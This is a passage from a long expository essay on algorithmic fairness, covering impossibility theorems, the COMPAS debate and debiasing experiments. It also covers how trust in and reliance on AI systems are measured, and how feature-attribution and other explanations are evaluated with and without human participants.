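A tolerance in percentage points can also hide large relative differences. With false positive rates of 12.8% and 8.0%, people in group A who don't reoffend are still 60% more likely to be flagged. In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) prefers to compare ratios for this reason, and also identifies a source of inequality unrelated to conflicting definitions. Small groups supply few training examples, so a model may learn to predict them badly even if the data contain no errors and a perfect rule exists. Than's worst-case proof rules out a guarantee that holds for all data, but a particular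 model trained on particular data may do well for everyone.

#### A budget for unfairness

How much unfairness must remain when perfect equality is out of reach? Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an exact answer for one setting. They measure two things: how far people with the same score differ in outcome between groups (miscalibration), and how far people with the same outcome differ in score (imbalance). They weight each gap by how many people it concerns and how mixed the groups are there. Then

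miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)].

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". It grows with the model's errors and with how unevenly the groups are spread between the two outcomes. The budget is zero if either factor is zero, and these two cases are the exceptions in the theorem by Kleinberg and his co-authors.

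In the table above, group A makes up 62.5% of the people who reoffend and 41.7% of those who don't, a difference of 0.208. To apply the identity to flags, we assign each person the share of reoffenders among everyone with the same label, which is 75% for those flagged and 23.5% for the rest. The mean squared error is then 0.182, and the budget is 0.182 × 0.208 = 0.038. The gap in false positive rates accounts for only 0.009 of this. The other 0.029 comes from people without a flag, of whom 33% reoffend in group A and 16% in group B. A court that checked only PPV would find that "high risk" means the same in both groups and miss this difference in what "low risk" means.

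The identity complicates Ghai's claim that fairness may not rise with performance. Halving the squared error would halve the total of the fairness gaps, so in this sense accuracy and fairness rise together. But the gaps are signed, so one that disadvantages group A can cancel one that disadvantages group B. The total can therefore shrink while a particular gap grows, and the identity does not determine which gap should matter most to a court. The result also assumes one characteristic that divides people into two groups, an outcome with two values, and scores that are correct on average for the whole population. For outcomes that take many values, such as income, greater accuracy can enlarge the total.

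#### When people respond to the rule

All these results take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying their taxes in full, knowing how an algorithm will judge them. Let t be the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies and f the chance for someone who doesn't. If a favourable decision is worth r, a person complies when doing so costs no more than r × (t − f).

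An authority could first equalise t and f between the groups, which makes the error rates equal. It could then adjust r for each group until both comply at the same rate. With equal base rates, predictive parity follows too. But if complying is generally costlier for one group, the authority can achieve all of this only by attaching different consequences to the same decision. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the average cost is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with the same spread. If complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points, the decision has to be worth two units more to the second group for both groups to comply at the same rate.

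Some societies accept arrangements like this, such as fines that rise with income. Penn and Patty don't recommend their scheme, which works only if people know the rule in advance and can act on it. They say it doesn't fit past criminal history or medical diagnoses, which can no longer respond to incentives. That makes it a poor remedy for COMPAS, which relies heavily on defendants' pasts.

#### Why a longer checklist does not settle it

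Another response to conflicting criteria is to check more of them. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of criteria can certify that a system is fair if the two groups' data differ at all, even if their base rates are equal. In the basic version of the proof, a criterion compares the groups' averages on some function of the data. For example, two groups of loan applicants might have the same average income, but one might have more very rich and very poor members. A check on average income would find no difference, but a check on the share of applicants earning under $20,000 would. An auditor could require the groups to match on that share too, but some other check would fail unless their data became identical.

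This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof counts any statistical difference between the groups as potential unfairness. Whether it matters that incomes vary more in one group is a moral question. Matsui Smola and Smola also proved that, under some assumptions about how the data vary, the largest difference an auditor could still be missing shrinks as the auditor adds well-chosen criteria. A list of criteria can therefore be useful evidence, but a system that meets them all may still be unfair in a way nobody thought to check.

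### What happens when engineers try to remove bias

In practice, engineers usually try to reduce a gap and then see what else has changed. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) describes the experiments behind the correlations in Ghai's dissertation. The researchers tested nine interventions from a widely used toolkit. Two alter the training data, four alter the training process, and three alter the model's predictions afterwards, for example by deciding borderline cases in favour of the disadvantaged group. The interventions were tested individually and in 50 combinations of two or three, on four standard datasets on income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing, and the results were scored on nine fairness metrics.

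Using interventions at more than one stage usually helped, but one intervention scored better than two in 44% of comparisons, and three did no better than two. Three also did worse than two on accuracy or F1 in 75% of comparisons. The share of cases in which the gap between groups was below one percentage point rose from 2% with no intervention to only 12% with three. The comparisons show how often one approach beat another, but not by how much. The experiments used a single simple type of model with default settings, and careful tuning might do better.

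The gap in error rates between two groups can narrow in ways that few people would call fair. In the income data, 13 approaches reduced the difference between men's and women's false negative rates, meaning the share of high earners whom the model classes as low earners. Ten of them raised the rate for men, women or both, and only three lowered it for both. Across the four datasets, F1 fell from 69% to 61% for the advantaged groups and from 63% to 49% for the disadvantaged ones. Ghai and colleagues call for metrics that take account of what happens to each group, as well as the gap between them. The results also support having somebody check each group's error rates before accepting a model because its gap has narrowed.

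Elzayn and Goldin found a similar pattern when they applied fairness methods to COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and methods that made the model less accurate tended to increase total unfairness.

The effect of a fairness constraint also depends on how large the disparity was to begin with. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group. The eight evaluations covered areas such as lending, health and education. The method reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the groups' selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where they had differed by less than five. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the method also reduced the disparity in the other five large-disparity cases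 when Narla excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on separate data. Still, a bank that applied the method automatically to every model could increase the disparity in some of them.

### Which differences are unfair?

Philosophers disagree about whether the conflicting criteria measure fairness. If only one of them does, the impossibility theorems are much less of a problem for fairness.

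Hedden argues that, of the eleven criteria, only calibration within groups could be a necessary condition of fairness. He uses a coin-flip example in which an algorithm that is clearly fair, and better than any alternative, violates all the others. In a simplified version, twenty people in room A each hold a coin; ten of the coins land heads 90% of the time and ten land heads 10% of the time. In room B, ten coins land heads 60% of the time and ten 40%. An algorithm knows each coin's exact chance and predicts heads whenever it is above 50%. Half of the flips in each room should come up heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B, and the positive predictive values are 90% and 60%. These rates differ because room B's coins are harder to predict, not because anyone has treated room B unfairly.

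Critics have raised two objections to Hedden's argument. Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi reply that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints, as Hertweck (2023) summarises in *People are not coins*. Misjudging a person, unlike misjudging a coin, can wrong them, and people may be hard to predict because someone neglected to collect data about them, which is not why room B's coins are unpredictable. Lily Hu questions the criterion that Hedden keeps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Hu's objection, a score that is calibrated for Black and white defendants will be miscalibrated for some other division of the same people unless it predicts perfectly. So the score does not mean the same thing for every group a person belongs to.

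Deborah Hellman, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has defended a more modest use of error rates. She compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, because a difference may reveal that a system's makers weighed the two kinds of mistake differently for each group. They may have worried more about jailing innocent people in one group and more about releasing dangerous people in the other. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as evidence of unfairness, not proof. Hedden can accept this, since he allows that a violated criterion may be a reason for suspicion, so the two disagree more about what should follow from the statistics than about the statistics themselves.

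Even as evidence, Hellman's ratio needs careful interpretation, because a suspicious-looking difference between groups can come entirely from their base rates, as it does in the table of two groups. The ratio there is 20/40, or 0.5, in group A and 8.6/40, or 0.21, in group B. Other researchers have proposed comparing the numbers of mistakes instead of the rates. The tool made 100 false positives and 200 false negatives in group A, and 60 and 120 in group B, so the ratio of those numbers is one to two in both groups. An investigator who found a difference in Hellman's ratio would still have to ask how the makers chose the cut-off.

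In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green (2021) argues that researchers run into the impossibility because they examine a decision in isolation from the society around it, and that a model which passes their tests can still deepen oppression. Green proposes drawing on theories of substantive equality, which consider people's social conditions as well as consistent treatment. For COMPAS, this would mean asking why Black and white defendants have different arrest rates, and whether a high score has to lead to jail. If the court offered help with housing or drug treatment instead, a false positive would do far less harm and the gap between 20% and 8.6% would matter less. In earlier work with Hu, Green wrote that calling an incompatibility of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The objection is a good one, but a judge deciding on bail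 can't change the arrest rates and still needs to know how often the tool is wrong about each group.

Lawyers have a similar dispute. In the United States, employment regulators use a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most favoured group. If the tool in the table screened job applicants and rejected those it flagged, 60% of group A and 76% of group B would pass. The ratio is 79%, just under the threshold. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that EU equality law has no such general threshold. European courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disparity is too large, and whether it is justified. A developer therefore cannot write the legal test into a model in advance. The paper proposes a standard measure of disparity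 that would give judges consistent statistical evidence while leaving the decision to them.

Fazelpour and Lipton similarly argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that justice and fairness have "no natural formulation within a purely predictive framework". Loi, Herlitz and Heidari nevertheless propose a general principle: a decision rule is fair only if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race, sex or other morally arbitrary traits. This becomes a formula only once somebody decides which features justify unequal outcomes. The principle requires equal error rates if the deciding feature is whether a person will in fact reoffend, and demographic parity if no feature justifies unequal outcomes. Some researchers put this choice to the people affected by the decisions.

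## Can trust in an AI system be measured, and should it be maximised?

Ghai's claim about trust looks easier to test than the claim about fairness, because researchers can ask people how much they trust a system or watch whether they follow its advice. But people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it and follow advice they don't trust, so a rise in either measure may be good or bad, depending on how well the system works.

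### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In an influential 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means acting on a system's output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank adviser in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). A customer may distrust the adviser but decide that following the advice is still the best option, or may trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

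Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define it relative to a "contract", meaning any commitment that the user expects the system to keep, such as being accurate, protecting privacy or not discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to what it does. A loan officer who uses the bank's model, for example, risks lending to someone who defaults. Without a risk that the user recognises, there is no trust to measure, so Jacovi and colleagues think that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task reveals little.

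A system can keep one contract and break another, as COMPAS did when its scores were roughly calibrated for Black and white defendants but its error rates were unequal. Once somebody has chosen the contract, trustworthiness is open to measurement. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, defines a score for it:

trustworthiness = P(the system keeps the contract | the evidence about its behaviour).

If the bank has plenty of records on the kind of applicant the contract concerns, it can estimate this directly. It has to rely on less direct evidence if the contract covers next year's applicants, or self-employed people who rarely appear in its records. Shen admits that ethical principles are hard to express in computable terms, but argues that developers should still do that work.

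Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A large budget may pay for both an accurate model and a polished screen. If the officers trust the model because of the screen, they would still trust it if it became much less accurate, so their trust is unwarranted even while the model works well. Researchers can test how much trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

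People misuse a system when they trust it more than its trustworthiness warrants, and neglect a useful one when they trust it too little. Suppose the bank redesigns the screen and officers' average trust rises from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale, while the model's accuracy stays at 86%. If the officers were already checking too little, the higher score is a bad sign. Schemmer and colleagues note that earlier research mostly tried to maximise trust or acceptance. Maximising trust makes sense if the advice is always right, or if the adviser's aim is to sell something.

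A developer who tries to maximise trust in an AI system could have a reason to keep people uninformed about AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes a study of 800 adults in Israel in which those who knew more about AI's role in society tended to trust generative AI less.

### Asking people

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale. It has twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 to 7. Researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements and take the average.

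In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores respond to trustworthiness. They gave 270 people in the United States a short story about a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans, or a medical diagnosis app. The system performed well in half of the stories and badly in the other half. Average trust in the medical app was 4.66 when it performed well and 2.66 when it performed badly. The gap was large for all three systems, between 1.6 and 1.9 standard deviations. Another 270 people read stories about honesty. The phone assistant, for example, either ranked plans by quality or put paying companies first without saying so. The gaps in trust were about as large or larger.

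McGrath and colleagues then cut the scale to three statements: that the person is confident in the AI assistant, that it is reliable and that the person can trust it. In two further studies with 362 people, the short version distinguished good systems from bad ones at least as well as the full version. It also detected differences in honesty, although none of the three statements mentions honesty. Researchers can put three statements to people repeatedly during a task, which is hard to do with twelve.

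These results count against the idea that trust is too subjective to measure. The studies also come close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, except that they compared different people instead of measuring the same people twice. But participants learned from the stories how the system had behaved, including details a real customer might never find out, such as that the phone plan had poor reception or that the first results were sponsored. The studies therefore show that trust follows what people know about a system, but not that it follows flaws they can't see. This means a questionnaire that is a valid measure of trust can still measure trustworthiness poorly.

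McGrath and colleagues also asked people what they intended to do rather than observing what they did, a limit they acknowledge. In the first two studies, trust scores and a few other factors together explained at least 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. Part of this may come from the wording, since "I can trust the system" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation". The link was weaker in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which recorded what people did with an AI's recommendations. Scores on its trust questionnaire explained only about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the AI (a correlation of 0.43). The questionnaires and tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

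### Counting what people accept

The simplest behavioural measure is the share of a system's outputs that a person accepts. Suppose an AI system suggests which of a bank's ten departments should handle each of 100 complaints, and 80 of its suggestions are right. Two clerks each accept 80 suggestions and reject the other 20. They decide the rejected cases from the complaint itself, which may lead them back to the department the system suggested, and each gets half of these cases right.

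| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 0 | 20 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 20 | 0 |
| Rejected cases the clerk then gets right | 10 | 10 |
| Final score | 90 | 70 |

Both clerks rely on the system 80% of the time, yet A scores 90 and B scores 70. A clerk who accepted 80 suggestions at random would on average accept 64 right ones and score 74, so B's choices are worse than chance. If both clerks accepted every suggestion, both would score 80, so this greater reliance would help B and harm A.

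The difference is larger when there are only two possible answers, such as whether a borrower will default, because rejecting the system's answer then means choosing the other one. A would score 100 and B would score 60. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the arithmetic for this case. As percentages of all decisions,

AI accuracy = right outputs accepted + right outputs rejected

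final accuracy = right outputs accepted + wrong outputs rejected.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

final accuracy − AI accuracy = wrong outputs rejected − right outputs rejected.

A person therefore improves on the system only by rejecting more wrong outputs than right ones, but they don't need to be very good at it. An officer who rejects 15 of the model's estimates, 8 wrong and 7 right, raises accuracy by one percentage point while accepting 12 other wrong ones.

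*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of loss: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and failing to tell cases apart. Clerks A and B differ only in how well they tell cases apart, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure.

#### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The obvious measure is the share of cases in which a person does this, which is 100% for A and 60% for B. Schemmer and colleagues object that it includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without the AI. They instead ask people to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them revise. They count only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both:

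relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a loan officer judges 100 past borrowers in this way. The officer and the model are both right about 50 and both wrong about 10. In 30 cases only the model is right, and the officer switches to its answer in 24 of them, so relative AI reliance is 80%. In the other 10 only the officer is right, and keeps the original answer in 4, so relative self-reliance is 40%. The officer ends up with 78 right answers, compared with 60 alone and 80 for the model. An officer who always switched would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second,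 and one who never switched would score 0% and 100%, so either measure is of little use alone.

This method is not fully realistic. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many workplaces people see the AI's decision before making their own, and that people who have already committed to an answer may stick to it.

Researchers have also not settled on one measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing approaches. For example, if the person and the AI both start out wrong and the person stays wrong, the traditional approach counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not apply to loan officers working with a real model.

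A single combined score can also mislead. In the complaints example, a clerk who accepted everything would show appropriate reliance in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for one who accepted 80 suggestions at random. The first clerk scores higher, although neither has distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants showed no measurable improvement in telling correct advice from incorrect.

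### Using what one does not trust

People can rely more on a source they trust less, because it is convenient or spares them embarrassment. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared correct and incorrect explanations of electrical engineering problems, some by people and some by AI, sometimes with the labels swapped. They trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but said they turned to AI more because they feared looking incompetent in front of a person and because AI was available at two in the morning. One student, who knew that AI makes mistakes, admitted to using it "way more than I probably should".

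Interviews with eight volunteers can't show how common this is, and the students reported their own reliance on AI, which no one observed. But the interviews suggest why making a system more accurate, or more open about its errors, might not change how much students use it. If they use AI to avoid embarrassment, they may still have that reason after being warned about its errors.

People may also not trust an AI system more when it helps them. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course and an AI assistant helped to catch the mistake. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. The adviser's errors lowered trust in the adviser, but the corrections did not measurably raise trust in the AI. The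 participants were split across six versions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Giving people some control over a system can make them more willing to use it, even when they know it is imperfect. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Considerably more chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. Allowing even small adjustments had this effect, and allowing larger ones made little further difference.

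People made better use of a good model when they could adjust its forecasts, which human-centred AI can claim as a success for control. But the model was the same whether or not they could adjust it, so its trustworthiness can't explain why more people chose it when they could. A bank might persuade its officers to use a bad model in the same way, by letting them change each estimate by a point or two. People may also use a model more without trusting it more, because being able to correct a forecast makes them less vulnerable to it. In one of the experiments, though, participants who could modify the forecasts were more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

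### When nobody knows the right answer

All the measures of appropriate reliance require knowing which outputs were right. The bank knows this for past borrowers, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used tasks with fixed answers, whereas the output of generative AI often has no fixed answer to be checked against. A summary of a loan file might be accurate but leave out what a particular reader needed, or an officer might keep half of it and rewrite the rest. Counting acceptances and rejections doesn't work well in either case.

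Even when the correct answers can be known, they are known only after the person has decided whether to rely on the system. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person may learn to spot, from random ones, which nobody can. If all of a system's errors are random and it is more accurate than the person, the person does best by accepting all of its advice. A case-by-case count would still record every error as over-reliance, so a poor score may be due to undetectable errors rather than a careless user. Conversely, Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time but in a pattern that users can recognise. A user who knows the pattern can have good reason to trust the model on some cases, despite its low overall accuracy.

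Disputes over fairness also affect how trust is measured. Suppose a loan officer overrides a model's recommendation to refuse a loan because the applicant's poor finances reflect past discrimination, and the applicant later defaults. By the usual measure, the officer was wrong to reject the model's output. Someone who thinks the bank owed this applicant a chance would disagree, and the repayment record can't settle that disagreement.

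## Can the quality of an explanation be scored?

One common reason to explain a model's output is to help people tell its right estimates from its wrong ones. A loan officer might find this easier if they could see why the model had flagged an applicant. People want explanations for other reasons too. A refused applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, or what to contest. A doctor needs to know whether a recommendation rests on something that doesn't hold for this patient, such as an out-of-date blood result. An engineer looks for faults across thousands of cases and may welcome a long technical printout that would be useless to the applicant or the doctor.

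In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other, and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. An applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan usually means "rather than approving it", but might mean "when it approved my brother", and the two questions can have different answers. People also expect an explanation to pick out one or two causes from many and to take account of what they already know. A printout of every input and its weight could be perfectly accurate and still not count as an explanation to the applicant. *Human-centred explanations for artificial intelligence systems* (2024) builds contrast into the interface by having users enter their own preferences and compare them with those behind the computer's recommendation.

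Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers use the word "interpretable" for several different properties. Some belong to the model itself, such as having a calculation that a person could work through by hand, or parts that each have a meaning. Others belong to explanations that developers add afterwards, such as a sentence in plain English or a set of similar past cases. Developers can add readable explanations to a model too large for anyone to follow, so the second kind of property is not evidence of the first.

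Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output, from how convincing it sounds. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds a third quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed evaluating explanations at three levels. At the most demanding level, the intended experts use the explanation in their real task. At the next level, ordinary people do a simplified task. At the least demanding level, a program computes a score without human participants.

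### Scoring an explanation without people

Most explanations of models that use tabular data, like the bank's, are feature attributions, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. The standard method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In the bank's case, the "players" are the facts about the applicant.

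Suppose the model uses only debts and years in the same job. Its average estimate of the probability of default is 10%, and its estimate for one applicant is 40%. If it knew only the applicant's debts, it would say 25% on average; if it knew only the job history, 15%. Revealing the debts first adds 15 points, and revealing them second adds 25 (from 15% to 40%), so debts get the average, 20 points. The job history adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so it gets 10. The two shares add up to the 30 points that separate this applicant from the average. For d features, the credit given to feature i is

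φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when it knows only those features. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.

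The deletion test is a common way to check whether such an attribution is faithful. A program removes the features one at a time, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and watches the output. If the ranking is right, the output should change quickly. One way to score this is

score = 1 − the average, over all the deletions, of the share of the total change that has happened so far.

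In a model with four features, 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the change has happened after successive deletions under one ranking, which gives a score of 0.175. Under another ranking, the figures are 10%, 20%, 40% and 100%, which gives a score of 0.575. The first ranking is better because lower scores are better.

### Three answers about one applicant

The model needs a number for an applicant's debts, so nobody can simply delete that input. Both the attribution method and the deletion test have to substitute another number, and the choice of number can change the result.

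Imagine that the model uses monthly repayments and ignores total debts. Half of past borrowers are high on both and half are low on both. The model estimates 40% for high repayments and 10% for low ones. Here is how three versions of the Shapley method would explain the 40% it gives to an applicant who is high on both:

| Where the missing values come from | Starting estimate | Credit to repayments | Credit to total debts |
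|---|---|---|---|
| Any past borrower, at random | 25% | 15 points | 0 |
| Past borrowers who match the applicant on the known feature | 25% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| A fixed reference borrower, low on both | 10% | 30 points | 0 |

Each row adds up to 40%, and each is a correct answer to some question. The second version gives credit to total debts because they indicate the probable repayments, even though the model doesn't use total debts. An applicant who received that explanation might work hard to reduce their total debts while keeping the same monthly repayments, and the model's estimate wouldn't change.

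The deletion test can't settle which version to use, because the tester also has to fill the gaps and may favour a method that fills them in the same way. Filling gaps also creates unrealistic applicants. If the tester swaps in low repayments but leaves the debts high, the borrower is unlike any in the records, and a model's behaviour on such cases may tell us little about how it treats real ones. Removing features one at a time can also hide their importance. If a model refuses anyone with either a past default or a court judgment, deleting only one of them for an applicant who has both doesn't change the decision. Even a perfect score would not show whether anybody could understand or use the explanation.

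In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores like this predict what happens when people read the explanations. They compared eight versions of the Shapley method on five datasets, including real financial transactions. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. For each case, participants saw the model's score, along with a bar chart of attributions and short written reasons in all but a comparison group of cases. They decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity.

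The version that filled gaps with zeros had the best average result on the deletion test, but participants rated it the least clear. None of the computed scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume they are easier to read. No version reliably made people's decisions more accurate, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by around 50% to 60%. The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss. Even so, a bank that chose its explanations by deletion score would have had no reason to expect better decisions, and its officers might have become more confident without deciding any better.

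### Testing explanations on people

Involving people doesn't guarantee a good test either, because an experimenter can set the wrong task or ask the wrong question. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed this with 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

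In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide, a proxy task researchers often used to test whether people understood a model. Participants predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation (64% correct), but trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates, and 62% said they would prefer that version. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Most had the AI's help, and 65 saw explanations. This time they preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients.

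Their preference was a poor guide to their performance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar plates gave the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 48%, roughly chance, for those who saw lists. A researcher who relied on the proxy task would have found no difference in performance, and one who relied on ratings from the real task would have picked the version that left people worse at catching errors. Explanations raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74%, but copying the AI every time would have given 75%.

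Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the proxy task forced people to think more than the real one did. People have to read an explanation to predict the AI's decision from it, but when judging a plate of food they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. A smaller study offers some support: 8 of 11 people who did the real task while thinking aloud preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention.

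#### A formula that hid a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a transparent model avoids these problems by showing readers its actual calculation. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added a fixed amount for each bathroom and square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but the researchers kept the predictions the same for nearly every apartment so that little varied except the presentation.

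In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better if they had. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its prediction was far too high. Everyone who had a model overestimated the price, but people who could see the formula stayed closer to the mistaken prediction than people who couldn't. The same thing happened with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

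The researchers thought the numbers in the formula distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. Two further experiments were consistent with this. In one, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the last experiment, with 800 people, some saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they saw no warning, but this difference essentially disappeared among those who did.

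Transparency can still be useful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartment the model would misprice because they could read its formula and see how much value it assigned to bathrooms. Seeing the formula helped them as engineers, but it hindered people who were trying to price an apartment.

#### From food and apartments to language models

Both experiments recruited members of the public online and used either a simulated AI or a very simple model. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the research of that period and found studies that asked people to predict which foods aliens would like or estimate how many jellybeans were in a picture. They warned that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones. Doctors treating patients might read explanations more carefully than online participants paid a few dollars,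 or less carefully because they are short of time.

Language models can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The effect of contradictions is a problem for scoring explanations by how coherent they seem, because the incoherence was a useful warning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a similar reason for caution about scoring, since explanations in that experiment raised appropriate reliance without helping people tell good advice from bad.

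These newer results still agree with the older ones that people's opinion of an explanation is weak evidence of what it does for them. It may even be possible to exploit this with misleading explanations. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when they saw misleading explanations instead of truthful ones that revealed the bias.

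### A separate test for each purpose

Defenders of measurement can accept all of this, because people discovered every one of these failures by measuring something better, such as how often users gave the right answer when the AI was wrong. The failures came from using one measurement as a stand-in for another. If the bank first states what an explanation is for, it can test whether the explanation serves that purpose.

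Some of these tests are fairly easy to run. If an explanation tells a refused applicant that repaying $3,000 of debt would have changed the decision, the bank can alter that figure and rerun the model to check. This requires no volunteers, although the bank would have to ask applicants whether they could follow the advice. To test explanations meant for engineers, it could plant a fault in a copy of the model and count how many engineers find it. For loan officers, it could show them past loans and record how often they reject the model's wrong estimates, with and without the explanation. The same explanation might do well on one of these tests and badly on another. To combine the results into a single score, the bank would have to decide how much the applicant's needs matter compared with the officer's.

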